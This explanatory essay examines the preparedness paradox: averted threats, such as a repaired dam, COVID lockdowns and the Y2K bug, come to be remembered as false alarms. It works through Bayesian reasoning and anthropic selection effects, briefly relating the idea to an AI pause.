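# The preparedness paradox: why averted threats are remembered as false alarms, and what that means for an AI pause

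## What is the preparedness paradox?

Engineers inspect an old dam above a town and find water seeping through its base. They warn that the dam could fail in a wet winter, the town pays for an expensive repair, and the dam holds. Ten years later, the residents remember the bill and the road closures but have never seen a flood. Some conclude that the dam was never going to burst and that the engineers exaggerated.

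The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a threat look smaller than it was. Harm usually persuades people that a danger was real, and good protection prevents the harm. This can happen even when protection is only partly successful. If strict building codes limit an earthquake's deaths to a few dozen, people may judge the earthquake by those deaths and wonder why the codes were needed. An AI pause, meaning a deliberate halt or limit on developing more capable AI systems, would face the same problem. If no catastrophe occurred during the pause, its opponents could say there had been nothing to fear, and its advocates could say the pause was the reason.

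Whether the residents below the dam are right depends on a counterfactual: what would have happened if nobody had repaired it. If the dam would have burst, it was an averted threat, meaning a real danger that would have caused serious harm if nobody had acted. If the dam would have stood anyway, the engineers raised a false alarm, which is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. Without repairs the dam would either burst or stand, and the town either repairs it or doesn't, which gives four cases.

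| | The town repairs the dam | The town does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The dam would have burst** | No flood (averted threat) | Flood |
| **The dam would have stood** | No flood (false alarm, needless repair) | No flood (false alarm, ignored) |

Residents who paid for the repair cannot tell from the dry town whether the threat was real. The town would be dry if the repair had prevented a flood, or if no flood had been coming and the repair was unnecessary.

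The table simplifies. Repairs can fail or only partly work, and most dangers are matters of probability. For example, a dam with a one-in-ten chance of failing each winter will get through most winters without repair. A false alarm also doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, described a useful false alarm to the radio host Steve Inskeep in *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which by her figure killed 250,000 people, governments taught coastal residents to run for high ground when the sea recedes. Some years later, another large undersea earthquake set off the alarms, people ran, and no wave came. Kayyem counts this as a success because nobody could know at the time whether a tsunami was coming, and because the evacuation showed that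 the system worked.

To tell an averted threat from a false alarm, one needs evidence from somewhere other than the quiet outcome. A neighbour who faced the same threat with less protection is a good place to look. Kayyem's example is the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of 2011, which led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant. The Onagawa plant stood closer to the epicentre and also took the tsunami, yet it shut down safely, which she puts down to years of preparation for exactly that kind of failure. Had Onagawa been the only plant on that coast, its safe shutdown might have passed for proof that tsunamis are no great danger to reactors. (Two plants differ in more than their readiness, of course, so one such pair is suggestive and no more.)

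### The history of the term

The phrase "preparedness paradox" once had a different meaning. General Omar Bradley, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, used it for a budgeting dilemma in July 1949, in the record of congressional hearings on a proposed toll crossing of San Francisco Bay. A country that spends more on its forces each year than it can afford may bankrupt itself, but a country that spends too little will not have an army ready for its missions. In a Boston speech reported by Time magazine, Bradley said there was a limit to what the United States could invest in its own security. Yet the army he had inherited in 1948 had shrunk from 10 million men to about 552,000, and The Wilson Quarterly's *The High Price of Victory* quotes his judgement that it "could not fight its way out of a paper bag."

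None of that concerns how people remember a danger. Bradley came near the modern idea in another speech, though he didn't use the phrase. Time reported that he told Chicago's Economic Club that Americans would stand by their arms while crises kept the danger vivid, but that a "war of boredom", with the danger out of sight, would test their willingness to pay. Later writers used the phrase for unrelated ideas. In 2017 the consultancy Roland Berger applied it to aerospace and defence executives who felt ready for geopolitical changes, which they could not influence, but unready for changes in technology, which they could.

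The idea in its present sense spread with COVID-19, at first often under other names. *A strange paradox*, an April 2020 article in The Conversation by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, describes one case. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published estimates of the virus's effects in Britain. If it spread unchecked, the team expected demand for intensive-care beds to reach 30 times capacity and half a million people to die. Under the milder measures the government then favoured, demand would still reach eight times capacity, and about 250,000 people would die. Within days the government switched to a lockdown. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, then lowered his forecast of deaths, and sceptics announced that he had admitted his mistake. Ferguson replied that he had lowered it because of the lockdown, and that his estimate for a Britain without controls had not changed.

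Boudry argues that critics of the lockdown had to dispute the estimated death toll for a Britain without controls, and that they could not do so by citing the actual toll, which occurred with controls in place. He grants that the estimate may have been wrong because of a faulty assumption or modelling error. He therefore shows which comparison to make but not how many people would have died without controls, which he could not have established in the first weeks of a pandemic.

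Fawcett (2020), in *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention*, described a similar case in North America. The television host Laura Ingraham had noted that the shortages of intensive-care beds and ventilators officials warned about had not appeared, and she blamed "faulty numbers" in the models. Fawcett instead credited weeks of social distancing. Two years later, Kayyem brought the idea to a wider audience in her book *The Devil Never Sleeps*. She told Inskeep that the more people prepare, the less destruction follows, and the more they wonder why they prepared. Her main example was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because of the way they stored dates. She discussed the "paradox of preparedness" again in Patja, Priess and Kayyem (2023), *Juliette Kayyem on Dealing with Disasters*.

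### Ideas that resemble it

Fawcett's "paradox of prevention" is easily confused with the prevention paradox in epidemiology. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name in *Strategy of prevention* (1981) for the way a measure can do a great deal for a population but very little for each person who takes part. This happens because a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose later illustrated it with Down's syndrome. In the data he used, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and so 51% of the affected babies. Mothers of 40 and over had a risk at least 18 times as high but accounted for only 13% of the affected babies. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern for dementia in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*. Over 29 years of follow-up,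 most cases arose among people whom doctors would have considered at normal risk.

Rose's paradox can hold even when everyone reasons correctly. A person who wears a seat belt for forty years and never crashes is right to say that the belt did nothing for him. He makes a mistake only if he infers that seat belts do nothing for the country. Rose's paradox can contribute to the preparedness paradox through that inference. Rose remarked that preventive medicine has few grateful patients because its successes are non-events.

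The self-defeating prophecy is more closely related to the preparedness paradox. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton mainly discusses the opposite case, in which a false rumour that a bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money and so ruins a sound bank. In a footnote he names its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the predicted event does not happen. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, argues that a self-fulfilling prophecy has two parts. A belief leads people to act in a way that makes it true, and they then mistakenly think it was true before they acted.

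The same two parts describe the dam, with true and false swapped. A warning leads people to act in a way that makes it untrue, and they then suppose it was untrue all along. "Self-defeating prophecy" names only the first part. The preparedness paradox is the misreading that may follow. Biggs adds that the misreading in his cases is not unreasonable, because beliefs often do follow the facts, as when teachers expect students to do well and most of those students have talent. Similarly, many warnings really are mistaken from the start.

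Either phenomenon can also occur alone. Maintenance crews prevent failures that nobody predicted, and a prophecy can defeat itself without any protective measure. *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, a post on the blog Unintended Consequences, quotes a commentator who argued in March 2016 that so many people expected somebody to stop Donald Trump from winning the Republican nomination that rival candidates and donors never bothered to do it.

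The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to a warning because the events predicted in earlier warnings did not happen. In the fable, the boy's first alarms were false, and the villagers were right about that when they stopped trusting him. People who lose trust after an averted threat are mistaken, because the threat was real and the response to the warning prevented it. The preparedness paradox can lead to the cry-wolf effect if people count averted threats as false alarms and then heed the next warning less. Studies of warnings are needed to determine whether real populations behave this way.

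The last of these ideas is named after levees, the embankments that keep rivers off the land beside them. A levee can persuade people that the land is now free of floods, and they build on it. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from one in 20 to one in 100, and the land behind it then fills up from 100 houses to 1,000. The average number of flooded houses rises from five a year to ten. The residents may think well of the levee and want to keep it, but they underestimate the danger that remains and so put more at risk. In the preparedness paradox, people underestimate the danger that existed before the protection, and the worry is that this leads them to neglect the protection or give it up.

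### Two claims and one abuse

People who invoke the preparedness paradox usually make two claims. The first is that people judge averted threats to have been smaller than they were. The second is that this misjudgement weakens later protection, because voters, officials or firms let a working measure lapse or refuse to pay for the next one. In his article, Fawcett moves from the first claim to the second when he predicts that success against the virus will make it harder to win support for climate policy.

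Either claim can be true without the other. A taxpayer may believe that the dam was never in danger and still vote for inspections because they are cheap. A measure can also lose support even when nobody doubts that it is needed. Fawcett cites a 2014 talk by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, who listed several obstacles to prevention that do not involve misjudging the threat. Two of them are that the rewards come late and that they often go to someone other than the person who paid.

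The examples from 2020 are thin support for either claim. They do show that some commentators made the faulty inference. But the sceptics Boudry describes were already playing down the virus before the lockdowns began, so their later reaction cannot show that successful prevention changed anybody's mind. A test of the claim about belief would ideally compare people's judgements of a past threat with an independent estimate of how bad it would have been without prevention. Evidence for the claim about later protection would ideally show that support fell because of an earlier success, with cost and fatigue ruled out as causes.

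The idea can also be abused. Anyone whose forecast of disaster fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster, and a forecaster who can always say this can never be proved wrong. Merton complained of the prophet who cites the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning, and the preparedness paradox can help such a prophet claim this even when events go against him. Boudry comes close to this kind of abuse. He faults the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer for listing the 2009 swine flu among epidemics that fell short of official worst cases without considering what the authorities did to prevent them. It is fair to ask about those measures, but Boudry offers no evidence that they made the difference in 2009, and a mild virus would have produced the same low death toll.

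"It was averted" is therefore as much a factual claim as "it was exaggerated", and anyone who makes it should explain what the protective action changed and what happened where nobody took it. Unintended Consequences raises this problem with the claim that preparation averted a Y2K disaster. The claim makes sense for countries that spent serious time and money on repairs, but it does not yet explain why the others avoided disaster too.

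## What can an uneventful outcome tell us about a warning?

A quiet outcome counts against a warning only to the extent that it was less likely if the warning was right than if it was wrong. This follows from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) explains that evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. If nobody had repaired the dam, ten years without a flood would count heavily against the engineers, because a dangerous dam would probably have burst. After a good repair, the town is almost as likely to stay dry if the dam was dangerous as if it was sound, so the same ten years count only slightly against them.

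Two quantities determine how much the residents learn from staying dry. Let q be the chance of disaster if the threat is real and nobody acts, and let e be the share of those disasters that prevention stops. If the threat is real, a disaster happens despite prevention with probability q(1 − e), so a quiet outcome has probability 1 − q(1 − e). If the threat is not real, a quiet outcome has probability 1. The odds that the threat was real, given a quiet outcome, are therefore the prior odds multiplied by 1 − q(1 − e).

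### A worked example

Suppose that before seeing the outcome, a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the dam is flawed (her prior). She thinks a flawed dam has an 80% chance of bursting without repair, and that the repair stops 95% of those bursts. Imagine 200 towns like hers, 100 below flawed dams and 100 below sound ones, that all pay for the repair. Without it, 80 of the flawed dams would burst. The repair stops 76 of those bursts, so four towns flood and 96 stay dry, as do the 100 towns below sound dams. Of the 196 dry towns, 96 (49%) have flawed dams. If her town stays dry, her belief that the dam was flawed should therefore fall by about one percentage point.

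Her neighbour forgets about the repair, so he expects only 20 of the 100 flawed dams to hold. He divides 20 by 120 and puts the chance that the dam was flawed at 17%. They started with the same prior and saw the same dry town, so the gap between her 49% and his 17% comes from his forgetting the repair, which is how the preparedness paradox arises.

A drop of one percentage point is small, but such drops add up. If a flawed dam faced the same danger every winter and the repair gave the same protection, the resident's belief should fall to 40% after ten quiet winters and to 11% after fifty. By then a flawed dam would probably have burst at least once, because the repair stops only 95% of bursts.

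An untreated comparison is a country, firm or group that faced the same threat without the preventive measure. Here, it is a second town below a dam of the same design that was never repaired. This town stays dry too. We assume that the two dams are either both flawed or both sound, and that if they are flawed, whether one bursts has no effect on whether the other does. Out of 100 flawed pairs, the first town stays dry in 96, and the second dam also holds in only a fifth of those, or about 19. Both towns stay dry in all 100 sound pairs, so the resident's belief that the dams are flawed is now 19 out of 119, or 16%, about the same figure her forgetful neighbour reached by mistake.

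But the second town may have benefited from the first town's repair. If both dams are on the same river and the repaired one is upstream, it holds back water that would have strained the lower one. This is spillover, in which one group's preparation also protects people who did not prepare. If spillover stopped 80% of the disasters the second town would otherwise have had, the town had an 84% chance of staying dry even if its dam was flawed. The resident's belief then falls only to 45%.

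The assumption of independence matters more as she compares more dams. If three unrepaired dams all held, independently of one another and with no spillover, her belief would drop below 1%. But flawed dams may burst only in a wet winter, and all of these dams share the same weather. One dry winter would then explain why no town flooded, and her belief would stay at about 17% however many neighbours she counted.

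### The danger of a circular argument

The resident's answer depends on her figure for the repair. The table keeps her other assumptions, with no spillover, and changes only that figure.

| Share of disasters that prevention stops (e) | Belief after a quiet outcome | Belief if an untreated comparison was quiet too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 38% | 11% |
| 95% | 49% | 16% |
| 100% | 50% | 17% |

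When e is 100%, a quiet outcome gives no information about the warning. Anyone free to choose e can therefore protect any warning from refutation, and people abuse the preparedness paradox this way. The argument is circular if the only reason to think the prevention worked is that no disaster came, and the only reason to think a disaster was coming is that the prevention worked. The last column shows why it helps to compare with untreated cases. Even a perfect repair on one dam cannot explain why an unrepaired dam held, unless the repair also protected that dam.

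A more honest advocate might admit to being unsure about e. Suppose the repair is equally likely to stop 95% of bursts or none. Of the 200 towns, the 100 with sound dams stay dry, as do 48 of the 50 with flawed dams and good repairs, and ten of the 50 with flawed dams and useless repairs. Towns with sound dams make up 63% of the 158 dry towns, compared with 50% of all the towns. The share with flawed dams and good repairs rises from 25% to 30%, so both the sceptic and the advocate can correctly say that the outcome favours their account. Only the share with flawed dams and useless repairs falls, from 25% to 6%. This may be part of why an uneventful outcome so rarely ends an argument.

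The estimate of e therefore has to come from other evidence, such as pressure readings before and after the repair, or the record of similar repairs on other dams. Sceptics need such evidence too. If they conclude from a dry town that the repair was needless, they are assuming that e was low, and the dry town is no evidence of that either. A claim on either side is testable only if the person making it can say in advance what observations would change their mind.

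### Evidence that separates the two cases

The most direct evidence of how much harm would have come without action is what happened in places that seem not to have acted. The comparison misleads if those places faced a weaker threat, benefited from preparations elsewhere, or prepared without announcing it. All of these are possible for Italy, which is often used as a comparison in arguments about Y2K. If a measure covers the whole planet, there is no unaffected country to compare, so scientists have to simulate a world without the measure, as they did for the ozone layer with "world-avoided" models.

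Faults found in testing are another kind of evidence about a warning. If engineers open the dam wall before repairing it and find a cavity, they know the flaw existed, whatever happens afterwards. They do not yet know whether the cavity would have burst the dam, or how much damage a burst would have done. A long list of faults is weak evidence for the warning if most were trivial. A thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence of a false alarm.

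Prevention is rarely perfect, and its partial failures show that the threat exists outside the laboratory. If 100 towns had flawed dams and each made the resident's repair, we would expect about four to flood anyway. If the dams fail independently, the chance that none would flood is under 2%. A lack of failures across many sites therefore suggests that the prevention was better than claimed or the threat was smaller. Partial failures cannot show how bad an unchecked disaster would have been, because the few small floods may be the worst the dams could cause.

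Towns that started repairs late can also provide evidence about the warning. If the threat was real and the work mattered, towns that started late and finished only half of their repairs should have had more trouble than towns that started early. That pattern is hard to explain if all the dams were sound. If the late towns had no more trouble, the result is harder to interpret, since they may have copied cheaper and better methods from the early ones or started late because they faced less risk.

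A precursor is a condition that comes before a disaster, like seepage through a dam, and can be measured without waiting for the disaster. Astronomers can count asteroids, for example. According to Open Philanthropy's *asteroid detection*, a grant-maker's brief review, NASA reports that surveys have found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one thought to have killed the dinosaurs. The review also cites a 2010 estimate by the US National Research Council that put the remaining risk at the equivalent of fewer than 100 deaths a year, a figure that did not have to be inferred from the lack of recent impacts. A precursor is only as useful as its known link to the harm, and many dams seep for decades without failing. If the precursor falls after people act, that also supports a higher figure for e, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

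Finally, researchers can verify each step of the causal mechanism. They might show in a laboratory that seeping water carries away clay, that the resulting channels weaken a wall, and that the repair stops the water. These results support both the claim that the threat was real and the claim that prevention worked, and they don't depend on the town having stayed dry. They usually don't establish how large the danger was or how fast it was developing, since a real mechanism could still take 500 years to bring down a dam.

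### Threats that would leave no observers

Some disasters would kill everyone who could learn from them. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short online essay, describes two civilizations that face the same yearly chance of an asteroid impact. Civilization A pays for monitoring and deflection, occasionally turns an asteroid away, and judges its policy a success. Civilization B spends nothing and also judges its policy a success as long as no asteroid hits. If one does hit, nobody is left to judge. Neglect therefore looks good to everyone alive to assess it, and *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* concludes that people should be highly sceptical of neglecting such risks. Civilization A is also better informed, because each asteroid it turns away is a measured precursor, while Civilization B has only its own survival as evidence.

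Researchers disagree about how strong that survival is as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's record of nearly four billion years with life gives "a false sense of security". Even if catastrophes sterilized most planets quickly, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

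*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the effect its best-known name and a simple model, first set out in Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, and people survive in five of those. So only five of the 55 worlds with people in them, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows with the deadliness of the eruption, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly extinguish humanity. The effect is strongest for hazards known mainly from Earth's own geological record. It barely affects estimates of collisions with stars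 or black holes, because astronomers can make those from the stars around us.

Thomas rejects this conclusion. He accepts that survivors in a dangerous world will tend to have seen unusually few eruptions, but he argues that long survival is itself evidence that the world is not very dangerous, and that the two effects cancel. Suppose that, in a longer history, people have lived through 22 such periods and find two eruptions in the record, again one in 11. Given that they survived, this record is about 15 times as likely if the true chance of an eruption per period is 50% as if it is one in 11. But humanity would survive all 22 periods only about once in 500,000 tries at 50%, compared with about 15% of the time at one in 11. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of nearly 80,000, which far outweighs the factor of 15, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true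 chance.

Thomas imagines two observers to show that it makes no difference who is looking. Jack is the latest in a long line of Earthlings, while Jill studies Earth from Mars and would exist even if an eruption had wiped out life here. Jill could have found a dead planet but found a living one, and she can clearly count that as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth, so he should draw the same conclusion, even though he could never have found the planet dead.

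Thomas also explains why the opposite view is tempting. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, and all of them had then reached 100, the researcher would have learned a great deal. Thomas thinks Earth's history resembles the second case in the relevant way. A contributor to the online discussion *against anthropic shadow* makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two six-chamber revolvers, one with one bullet and the other with five, and survives one pull of the trigger. The player could not have observed any other result, but the odds are now five to one that he picked the safer gun.

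The objection is persuasive, but Thomas relies on a contested premise about matching one's beliefs to known chances when the number of people who ever live depends on the outcome. The roulette argument, as its author notes, covers only the case in which one world exists. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) goes further and argues that selection problems have nothing special to do with observers, since the same reasoning applies to any set of things that someone might have sampled unevenly. On that view, Civilization B makes the same mistake as a person who surveys only the firms still in business and concludes that going without insurance works well.

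Another check is to look for near misses, which are events that could have caused a disaster but did not, by luck or by design. If eruptions or impacts that usually kill everyone had been common, there should also have been some that almost did. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* doubts that scientists know of any, and so considers the anthropic shadow a weak argument when applied to asteroids and supervolcanoes. But the commenter also suggests that observers in a riskier world might see much the same record. The best candidate for a near miss is the Toba eruption in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people, though Ćirković himself calls that hypothesis speculative.

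The dispute matters less when there is evidence from outside Earth's own history. Tegmark and Bostrom use the other planets as untreated comparisons. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, which suggests that such collapses are rare. This again assumes independence, meaning that the collapse of another planet would not have destroyed Earth as well. Distant comparisons can't help with a disaster that would spread at the speed of light, so for those they use Earth's age. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given planet less often than about once in a billion years.

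In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. They then tested whether selection could have biased this result, by assuming that humans had to pass some unlikely step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could do the calculation. In their simplest model, this raised the upper limits by less than a factor of two, even when the step was extremely improbable. If extinction were frequent, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so early, and would look back on a short past. The record would be uninformative only if science took a fixed and very long time to arrive, which they consider implausible.

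This reassurance doesn't cover new dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for nuclear or biological warfare, because our ancestors never faced them. Even on Thomas's view, a short record is weak evidence. Suppose people give even odds that a danger is real, and that a real one would have a 1% chance of ending humanity each year. Without any correction for selection, 30 quiet years should lower their belief that it is real from 50% to about 43%. Lowering that belief to 1% would take roughly 460 quiet years.

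## Was the Y2K bug a disaster averted or an exaggerated scare?

During the 1990s, experts warned that the Y2K bug, a fault in the way many computers stored dates, could make computers fail all over the world on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing it. Very little went wrong on the day. The people who had run the repairs said they had prevented a disaster, but critics said none would have happened without the repairs.

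The evidence goes beyond the quiet outcome. Engineers tested many systems before the date, some systems failed despite the repairs, and some countries and firms did much less to prepare than others. This evidence is patchy, but it suggests that the danger was real for some systems and exaggerated for others.

### The fault and the repairs

Programmers in the 1960s usually wrote the year with two digits, so 1962 became 62. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) calls this sensible for the time, because data was kept on 80-column punched cards and storage was expensive. Few programmers expected their work to last until 2000. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, had written such programs and reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he was "one of the culprits". Later programmers kept the habit, partly so that new systems could exchange data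 with old ones.

Suppose a hospital program calculates a patient's age by subtracting the last two digits of her birth year from those of the current year. For a woman born in 1962, the result is 99 − 62 = 37 in 1999, but 00 − 62 = −62 in 2000. Depending on the rest of the program, it may then stop with an error message, drop the minus sign and treat her as 62, or use the negative age in another calculation and print a wrong answer that looks normal. Programs that charged interest, checked expiry dates or sorted records by date relied on similar comparisons.

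Some of these errors appeared long before 2000, because many programs handle future dates. In the late 1980s the stock system of the British retailer Marks and Spencer is said to have rejected a delivery of tinned meat that expired in 2000, because it treated the year as 1900. Two-digit years could also make a program mistake a person's age by a century. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds, because her birth year was recorded as 88 and 92 − 88 = 4.

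There were other date faults besides the main one. Many personal computers reset to 1 April 1980 if their internal clock supplied a date outside the range from 1980 to 2099. Some programmers had used 99 as a code for the last record in a file. Others failed to treat 2000 as a leap year, because they knew that century years usually aren't leap years but forgot that every fourth one is. The faults also affected embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, production lines and medical equipment. A British government campaign put the number of embedded systems at about 7 billion in 1996 and reported a failure rate in tests of around 5%, rising to between 50% and 80% for the more sophisticated ones.

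Software had always had errors, but engineers worried that the Y2K bug might make many unrelated systems fail in the same hours, along with backups of the same design.

Remediation, the work of finding and repairing faulty date handling before 2000, usually took one of a few forms. The most thorough was date expansion, in which programmers rewrote every stored year with four digits. They had to change programs, files and databases together, and at the same time as every other company that exchanged data with theirs. Windowing was cheaper. Programmers left the two-digit years in the data and added a rule to the program, for example that 00 to 19 means 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 means 1920 to 1999. The woman's age then comes out correctly as 2000 − 1962 = 38. However, connected systems have to use the same rule, and the repair eventually stops working. Under this rule, the program reads 2020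 as 1920. Thomas remarks that nobody knows how many windowed programs have yet to fail.

Many companies replaced the whole system instead. Suppliers and consultants liked to recommend replacement because it paid them better, and customers often added new features, ran late and cut testing short. At the other extreme, an operator could set the clock back some years and ignore the wrong dates that came out. Most repairs outside the United States were temporary fixes of this kind, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

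The price of repairs fell sharply, which became important in the later argument. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes under United Nations auspices with World Bank funding, put the cost in 1996 at $1 to $2 per line of business code. Analysts expected a shortage of programmers to push the cost above $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents because software companies had written tools that found and corrected the errors automatically.

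### What testing found and what still failed

The simplest test was to set a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out, and the clocks that recorded working hours stopped. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000. They could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. Thomas takes these cases from newspapers, websites and official papers, but he also reports one from his own consultants, who found an error on BP's oil platforms. BP told them that this discovery alone justified its entire Y2K programme.

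Such cases are a poor guide to how common the fault was, because people remember and repeat the alarming ones. They can also sound worse than they were. When a reactor shuts down because its computers malfunction, its owner loses some electricity output, but the reactor is in a safe state.

Full counts are more informative, such as the one from the food company Kraft, which tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run production machinery. Only 83 of them used dates, and three of those had a fault, which is about 4% of the controllers that used dates and 0.4% of the total. Kraft could find those three only by checking, and it said it would have to stop any process whose controller went wrong, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked. Still, the overall fault rate was far below the 15% that the British campaign described as typical of manufacturing.

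The forecasts for embedded chips in general were much less accurate. The Senate committee noted that in late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysts of the test results expected 0.001%, or one in 100,000, to fail. The earlier forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2,000. The committee had no reason to exaggerate this error, since it went on to defend the whole repair effort.

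Hundreds of systems did fail in January 2000. In South Korea, about 900 families lost their heating. Police in Hong Kong had to type drivers' birth dates into breath-testing machines. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 because its computer calculated that he had kept a film for 100 years. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Some reports should be read with caution. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns but cites a news page that is no longer available. The Senate committee's list for nuclear plants consists mainly of minor faults in systems that did not affect safety. The committee also said it could not verify the incidents it listed.

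The most serious known Y2K failure happened in England. Laboratories estimate the chance that a baby has Down's syndrome partly from the mother's age. Nine hospitals used a program called PathLAN, which had worked for a decade but began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results, and some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

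### The sceptics' case

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) gives the fullest argument that the repairs were mostly a waste. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had published sceptical newspaper columns before 1 January 2000. He accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and had some useful side effects, but he thinks most of the money did no good, including most of the A$12 billion that Australia reportedly spent. He favoured "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break, for all but a few critical systems.

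Part of his argument is that organisations expect computer errors, so they keep backups and design dangerous equipment to fail safely, as when the gates at a railway crossing drop shut if the power goes off. He reasons that a vital embedded device was unlikely to depend on the right date, because the date would be lost whenever somebody changed the battery. He also points out that date errors must have occurred in every leap year since the 1960s without causing any trouble worth reporting.

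The shutdown of an aluminium plant in 1996 shows that a date error could do expensive damage in heavy industry. The plant's control program subtracted the number of the day from 366 and accepted only positive results. On 31 December, day 366 of a leap year, the result was zero, and the plant shut down at once, which damaged its equipment. But the case also gives some support to fix on failure, because a sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, and its staff heard about the shutdown in time to override the program by hand.

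Quiggin's most original argument is that the failures in 1999 indicated how many to expect in 2000. Some failures were due early, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999 and many programs looked months ahead. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to spread concern about Y2K, forecast that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of that year. Yet nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. Since the forecast implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even if everyone had stopped repairing their systems.

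This was a good argument, and people could have made it at the time, but it has gaps. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was three, and failures were independent, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none. The expected number for 2000 would then have been five or six, which would have been bad for a few organisations but nothing like a collapse. More importantly, the early failures were not a fair sample. They came from programs that process future dates, such as those for budgets, bookings and bank cards. A controller that checks only the current date gives no warning before midnight, and Gartner's own chart showed failures of embedded systems bunched around the New Year. Large companies had also been repairing their software for years by then, which partly explains why 1999 was calm.

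His other main evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. The body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Quiggin says governments and firms in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and Western governments made plans to evacuate their diplomats from the region. By the time midnight reached New York, it was clear that Eastern Europe's computers were working.

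Small firms were the third group. The United States had more than 23 million of them, and surveys had shown that many were not ready, but few reported trouble. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which led the American effort, explained that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. It added that more than 70% of companies had experienced Y2K faults before 2000, almost all without the public noticing. Quiggin replies that this describes fix on failure working, and he seems to be right.

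Quiggin thinks so many institutions spent so much because the incentives were lopsided. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get modest thanks for saving money and a great deal of blame if anything broke, while one who argued for checking everything ran almost no risk, because he could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. The threat of lawsuits made this imbalance worse, especially in the United States, and Quiggin thinks it helps explain why the English-speaking countries were the keenest on repairs.

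Quiggin also complains that nobody checked afterwards whether the money had been well spent. Australia's official account was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits. The President's Council published about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities. The complaint is justified, but without such a check Quiggin has no measurement of how much was wasted either.

### A survey from before the date

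Ross Anderson (1999) published his doubts about the Y2K threat in *The Millennium Bug* on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew how the New Year would go. Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge who sat on the university's Y2K committee, had started out worried. In July 1998 he told colleagues that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious disruption across Britain, such as power cuts of more than two days, and only a 20% chance that the bug would do no measurable harm to the economy. He had bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly with Y2K in mind.

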